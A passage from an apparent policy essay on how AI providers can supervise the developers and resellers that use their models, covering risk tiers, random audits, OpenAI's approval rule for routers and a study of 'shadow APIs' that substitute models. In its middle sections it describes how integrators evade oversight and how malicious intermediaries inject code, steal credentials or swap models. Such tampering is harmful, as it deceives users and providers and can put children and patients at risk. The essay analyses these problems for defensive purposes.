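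A provider would do better to let some facts put a product in the top tier by themselves than to give points for each fact and add them up. With a points total, a toy with few buyers might score lower than a popular email tool. Low sales are a poor reason not to supervise a small toy maker, since it may have less money and expertise than a large one.

| Tier | Examples | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
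| Basic | Email summariser, hobby project | Stated purpose, automated monitoring, a way to report problems |
| Middle | Bank help desk, popular coding agent | The same, plus the integrator's own safety tests and occasional checks |
| High | Talking toy, therapy app, agent that moves people's money by itself | The same, plus review before launch and random audits |

The provider can also help integrators meet a higher tier's requirements. For example, OpenAI has published safety policies that developers can use to adapt their products for teenagers. OpenAI could require the maker of a homework app to adopt these policies or show that the app's own rules are equally effective.

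Tiers make the detector's flags more informative. Suppose 20,000 of the million integrators are in the high tier and 5% of them are seriously breaking the rules, while the total number of offenders stays the same. The detector would flag 1,280 high-tier integrators, and about 70% of those flags would be correct. It would flag 23,120 integrators in the other tiers, but only about 16% of those flags would be correct. Reviewers should start with the 1,280, which would take one person less than a year and a half.

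### Random checks

A provider that investigates only flagged integrators learns nothing about the 500 offenders its detector missed. It may even think the detector is perfect, since the detector found every violation it knows about. The provider can correct this by also checking some unflagged integrators at random.

In the example, 100 of the 18,720 unflagged integrators in the high tier are breaking the rules. A random sample of 1,000 would include about five of the 100, enough to show that the detector is missing violations. In the lower tiers, a sample of the same size would most likely include none. The provider should therefore spend most of its audit time on the high tier. Auditing one in ten of these integrators each year would take about 44 staff-years.

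The lower tiers need a different kind of check, to find products that shouldn't be there. A reviewer could spend 15 minutes comparing an integrator's stated purpose with its website and the general topics in its traffic. This would make it easy to spot, for example, a talking stuffed animal that the integrator had described as a "voice assistant". Ten thousand of these checks would take one person less than a year and a half.

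Random selection also makes it harder for a provider to pick on its competitors, especially if an outside auditor draws the names.

### How integrators might avoid a higher tier

The simplest way for a developer to evade a provider's supervision is to lie about the product. A toy maker could describe its talking bear as a general voice assistant and leave children out of the system prompt. That would also make the bear more dangerous, because the model would have less reason to treat the speaker as a child.

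An integrator could also split one product across several accounts. If closer supervision begins at 10,000 users, a company with 90,000 could open ten accounts with 9,000 users each. The provider should therefore count users by product, not by account, and look for accounts with the same payment details, web address or nearly identical prompts. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, covers how the company investigates and disrupts coordinated campaigns to extract its models' capabilities. Some of the same methods might reveal a product split across accounts.

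Stricter tiers give integrators more reason to misrepresent their products, so a provider should try to make honest disclosure worthwhile. It could offer high-tier integrators a named contact, faster appeals and early warning of model changes. These benefits cost the provider little, and a company would struggle to claim them while hiding its product from the provider. An integrator could still move to downloaded weights or buy access through a company that vets its customers less closely.

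### Letting intermediaries do the checking

A provider could reduce its work by having intermediaries supervise their own customers. Trademark courts have occasionally let an owner rely on a licensee's quality control, but only where the two had a close relationship, and usually some checks as well. A provider could have that kind of relationship with 50 intermediaries, but not with a million integrators.

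If 300,000 of the million integrators use the model through those 50 companies, auditing each intermediary for 400 hours would take about 11 staff-years, while auditing each of their customers for 40 hours would take more than 6,600. Auditing only the intermediaries is enough only if they supervise their customers properly.

The provider could test an intermediary by opening accounts with it as 20 invented companies that plainly break the rules, and counting how many it catches. The provider might set a pass mark of 15. An intermediary that catches 90% of violations would fail this test only about 1% of the time, and one that catches half would pass only about 2% of the time. The test accounts would have to look like ordinary customers and break the rules in different ways, or the intermediary could learn to recognise them.

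Intermediaries also have a weak incentive to check their customers closely. They usually earn money from each customer's use, and a lenient intermediary can attract customers that stricter ones reject. The provider has the same conflict of interest, but it has more to lose if a scandal damages the model's reputation.

Intermediaries also have limited knowledge of the products they serve. A router that passes text between a toy and a model has never seen the toy either, so it can check who its customers are and stop serving them, but it has little basis for judging whether the toy suits a small child. A company that sells only hospital software would know much more about its customers' products. Providers should have routers identify customers and enforce bans, and either leave product tests to specialized intermediaries or run the tests themselves.

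### OpenAI's approval rule

OpenAI has started to rely on intermediaries in this way. Since November 20, 2026, any service that lets third parties directly access OpenAI's models, such as a router, has needed the company's review and approval first. A company that builds directly on the API, such as a toy maker, does not need approval merely because it uses a model to power its own product's features. This is almost the reverse of OpenAI's old App Review, which approved individual products.

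OpenAI announced the change in *Broad access through consistent standards*, a post that its *Safety* news page dates to October 21. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), approved services must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, address concerns and align their enforcement. Huxiu interprets the last requirement to mean that a user banned from one approved service may not simply move to another. It adds that OpenAI promised to base enforcement on documented behaviour and risk, and to reconsider a restriction if the restricted party makes meaningful changes. OpenAI gave no details of how this would work.

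Coordinated enforcement would make it harder for a suspended toy maker to return through someone else's account, because an approved router should refuse to serve it. But routers would enforce mistaken bans too, so a successful appeal should restore access everywhere at once. OpenAI lets people appeal its enforcement decisions, but a router's customer may not know whether to appeal to the router or to OpenAI.

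The line between an intermediary and an app isn't always clear. A coding tool may add many features but still let its users choose GPT from a menu and type whatever they like. A reseller could add a few trivial features and call itself an app. A sensible test would be whether customers can write their own system prompt and receive the model's reply largely unchanged. If they can, they are in effect using the provider's API, and someone should ask what they are building.

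### Safety and commercial motives

The safety case for the rule is fairly strong. If a reseller doesn't pass on safety identifiers, the provider can't block one abusive customer without cutting off the rest. Resale can also hide a company that is collecting a model's outputs to train a competing one. OpenAI warns in its policy that such training can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards.

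Some intermediaries are dangerous. According to Huxiu, the study *Your Agent Is Mine* tested 28 paid services bought from online sellers and 400 free ones. Nine injected malicious code, 17 tried to steal Amazon cloud credentials planted as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency. An intermediary that can insert code into a reply could also change what a toy bear says to a child.

But Huxiu argues that OpenAI is also protecting its income. Some resellers use pools of stolen, shared or discounted accounts and charge 5% to 30% of the official price. In Huxiu's view, OpenAI could have shut the resellers down but prefers to keep them, because they reach customers it can't easily serve, do some of the policing of those customers, and can watch for attempts to copy its models. The article compares this approach to that of the imperial court in the Chinese novel *Water Margin*, which pardons a band of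 outlaws and then sends them to fight its enemies. Huxiu admits that some of this is speculation.

It also expects the rule to favour large, established services. OpenRouter can probably afford the necessary staff, especially since Stripe, a payments company, announced in August that it was buying OpenRouter. The rule would be much harder to follow for b.ai, which promotes anonymous payment and lets customers log in with a blockchain account. b.ai would have to identify its users well enough to investigate them, or stop offering GPT.

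OpenAI is hardly abusing its power when it stops the sale of stolen accounts, even if doing so also makes it money. Its control over honest intermediaries is a more serious concern. Routers sell access to Claude and Gemini alongside GPT, so OpenAI now decides whether a business that sells its rivals' models may also sell GPT. The usage policy gives no criteria or deadline for approving these businesses. If OpenAI published both, along with the number of services it approved and refused, outsiders could judge whether it was using the approval rule mainly for safety.

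### Anthropic and the cloud hosts

Anthropic's newest rule restricts who can use Claude. It is a change to the company's usage policy, which Anthropic described as a clarification, and it took effect on November 12, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), it bars the use of Claude in unsupported regions, and by any organisation that is incorporated or headquartered in one, or that is controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations there.

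The two companies' rules would therefore restrict different customers. A router in a supported country with local owners would pass Anthropic's ownership test but would still need OpenAI's approval. A toy maker with a majority owner in an unsupported region would fail Anthropic's test and fall outside OpenAI's new rule, whether or not its toys were safe.

Cloud hosts rely on a direct contract with each customer. They know who pays and can usually suspend that customer. Hosts also pass on the model provider's rules. For example, the documentation of Databricks, a data and AI platform, contains a copy of OpenAI's usage policies from 2025. OpenAI has since changed its wording on licensed advice. Because copies can become outdated in this way, hosts would do better to link to the current policy.

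A cloud host is a better supervisor than an anonymous reseller because it has a reputation to protect and can trace its customers, but, like a router, it seldom sees the finished product.

### The study of shadow APIs

Approval helps only if intermediaries apply for it and supply the model they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied services that often do neither. It defines these "shadow APIs" as resellers that claim to offer official models, get around regional restrictions, sell access under their own credentials and don't document where they get it. The definition excludes OpenRouter and cloud services such as Azure, so the results don't cover them.

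The researchers began with papers from two AI conferences in 2024. They identified 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 of which used at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for the web addresses of these shadow APIs, which led them to more services, and repeated the search until they found no new ones. They found 17 services in total, used in 187 academic papers. Individuals whose identities were unclear ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

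They chose three of the services to test in depth because these were popular, open to the public and offered a wide range of models. On each service they tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model on one service), and compared the results with those from the official APIs. They averaged every experiment over three trials.

The shadow services' performance differed from that of the official APIs by as much as 47.21%. On MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's own API but only about 37% through each of the three shadow services. Safety was also unpredictable, with some harmfulness scores well below the official model's and others nearly twice as high.

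The researchers checked each model's identity by fingerprinting, which means sending it carefully designed questions and comparing its answers with those of known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (46%) failed, and another three differed substantially from the official model.

The performance gaps don't prove that a service swapped the model, because a reseller might instead have shortened the replies, added its own instructions or had technical faults. Huxiu attributes the gaps to limits on computing time and extra filtering, but the study doesn't. A fingerprint that matches another model is better evidence of a swap, though Zhang and colleagues don't treat it as proof. They also don't extend their results to the other 14 services. The study is still strong evidence that a model's name on an unofficial service can't be trusted.

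### What the study means for end users and providers

An end user has almost no way to find out about a swap. Suppose a start-up builds a medical app on what it believes is Gemini 2.5 Flash. At the rates in the study, the app would answer only about 370 of a thousand exam questions correctly, instead of about 840. Patients would read fluent, confident replies either way. The start-up might not know either, especially if it relied on Google's published results instead of running its own tests. Even careful tests before launch would not be enough, because a reseller can change the model the next day.

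If an integrator swaps out a provider's model, the provider can't see the swap in its logs because the requests never reach it. Parents may then blame OpenAI for a toy bear's bad advice that came from a cheaper, undisclosed model. Before punishing an integrator or apologising for a product, a provider should therefore check that its own model produced the reply, for example by searching its logs for something a tester said to the toy.

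OpenAI's approval rule won't remove these services, because a seller that hides its name is unlikely to ask for permission. Zhang and colleagues trace the demand for them to high prices, payment barriers and regional restrictions. Most of the researchers whose papers they found work in places such as China, where people can't buy some of the models directly. There may be good security reasons for stricter rules on location and ownership, but such rules will probably also send some customers to sellers that nobody supervises.

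Providers can at least make honest intermediaries easier to recognise. A public list of approved services would let a toy maker check a seller before signing up. As a stronger measure, the provider could attach a digital signature to each reply, covering the text and the name of the model. The intermediary would pass the signature on, and the integrator's software could check it automatically. If a reseller had swapped the model or altered the reply, the check would fail. An intermediary with a legitimate filter could send both the original and the edited version, so the integrator could see what had changed.
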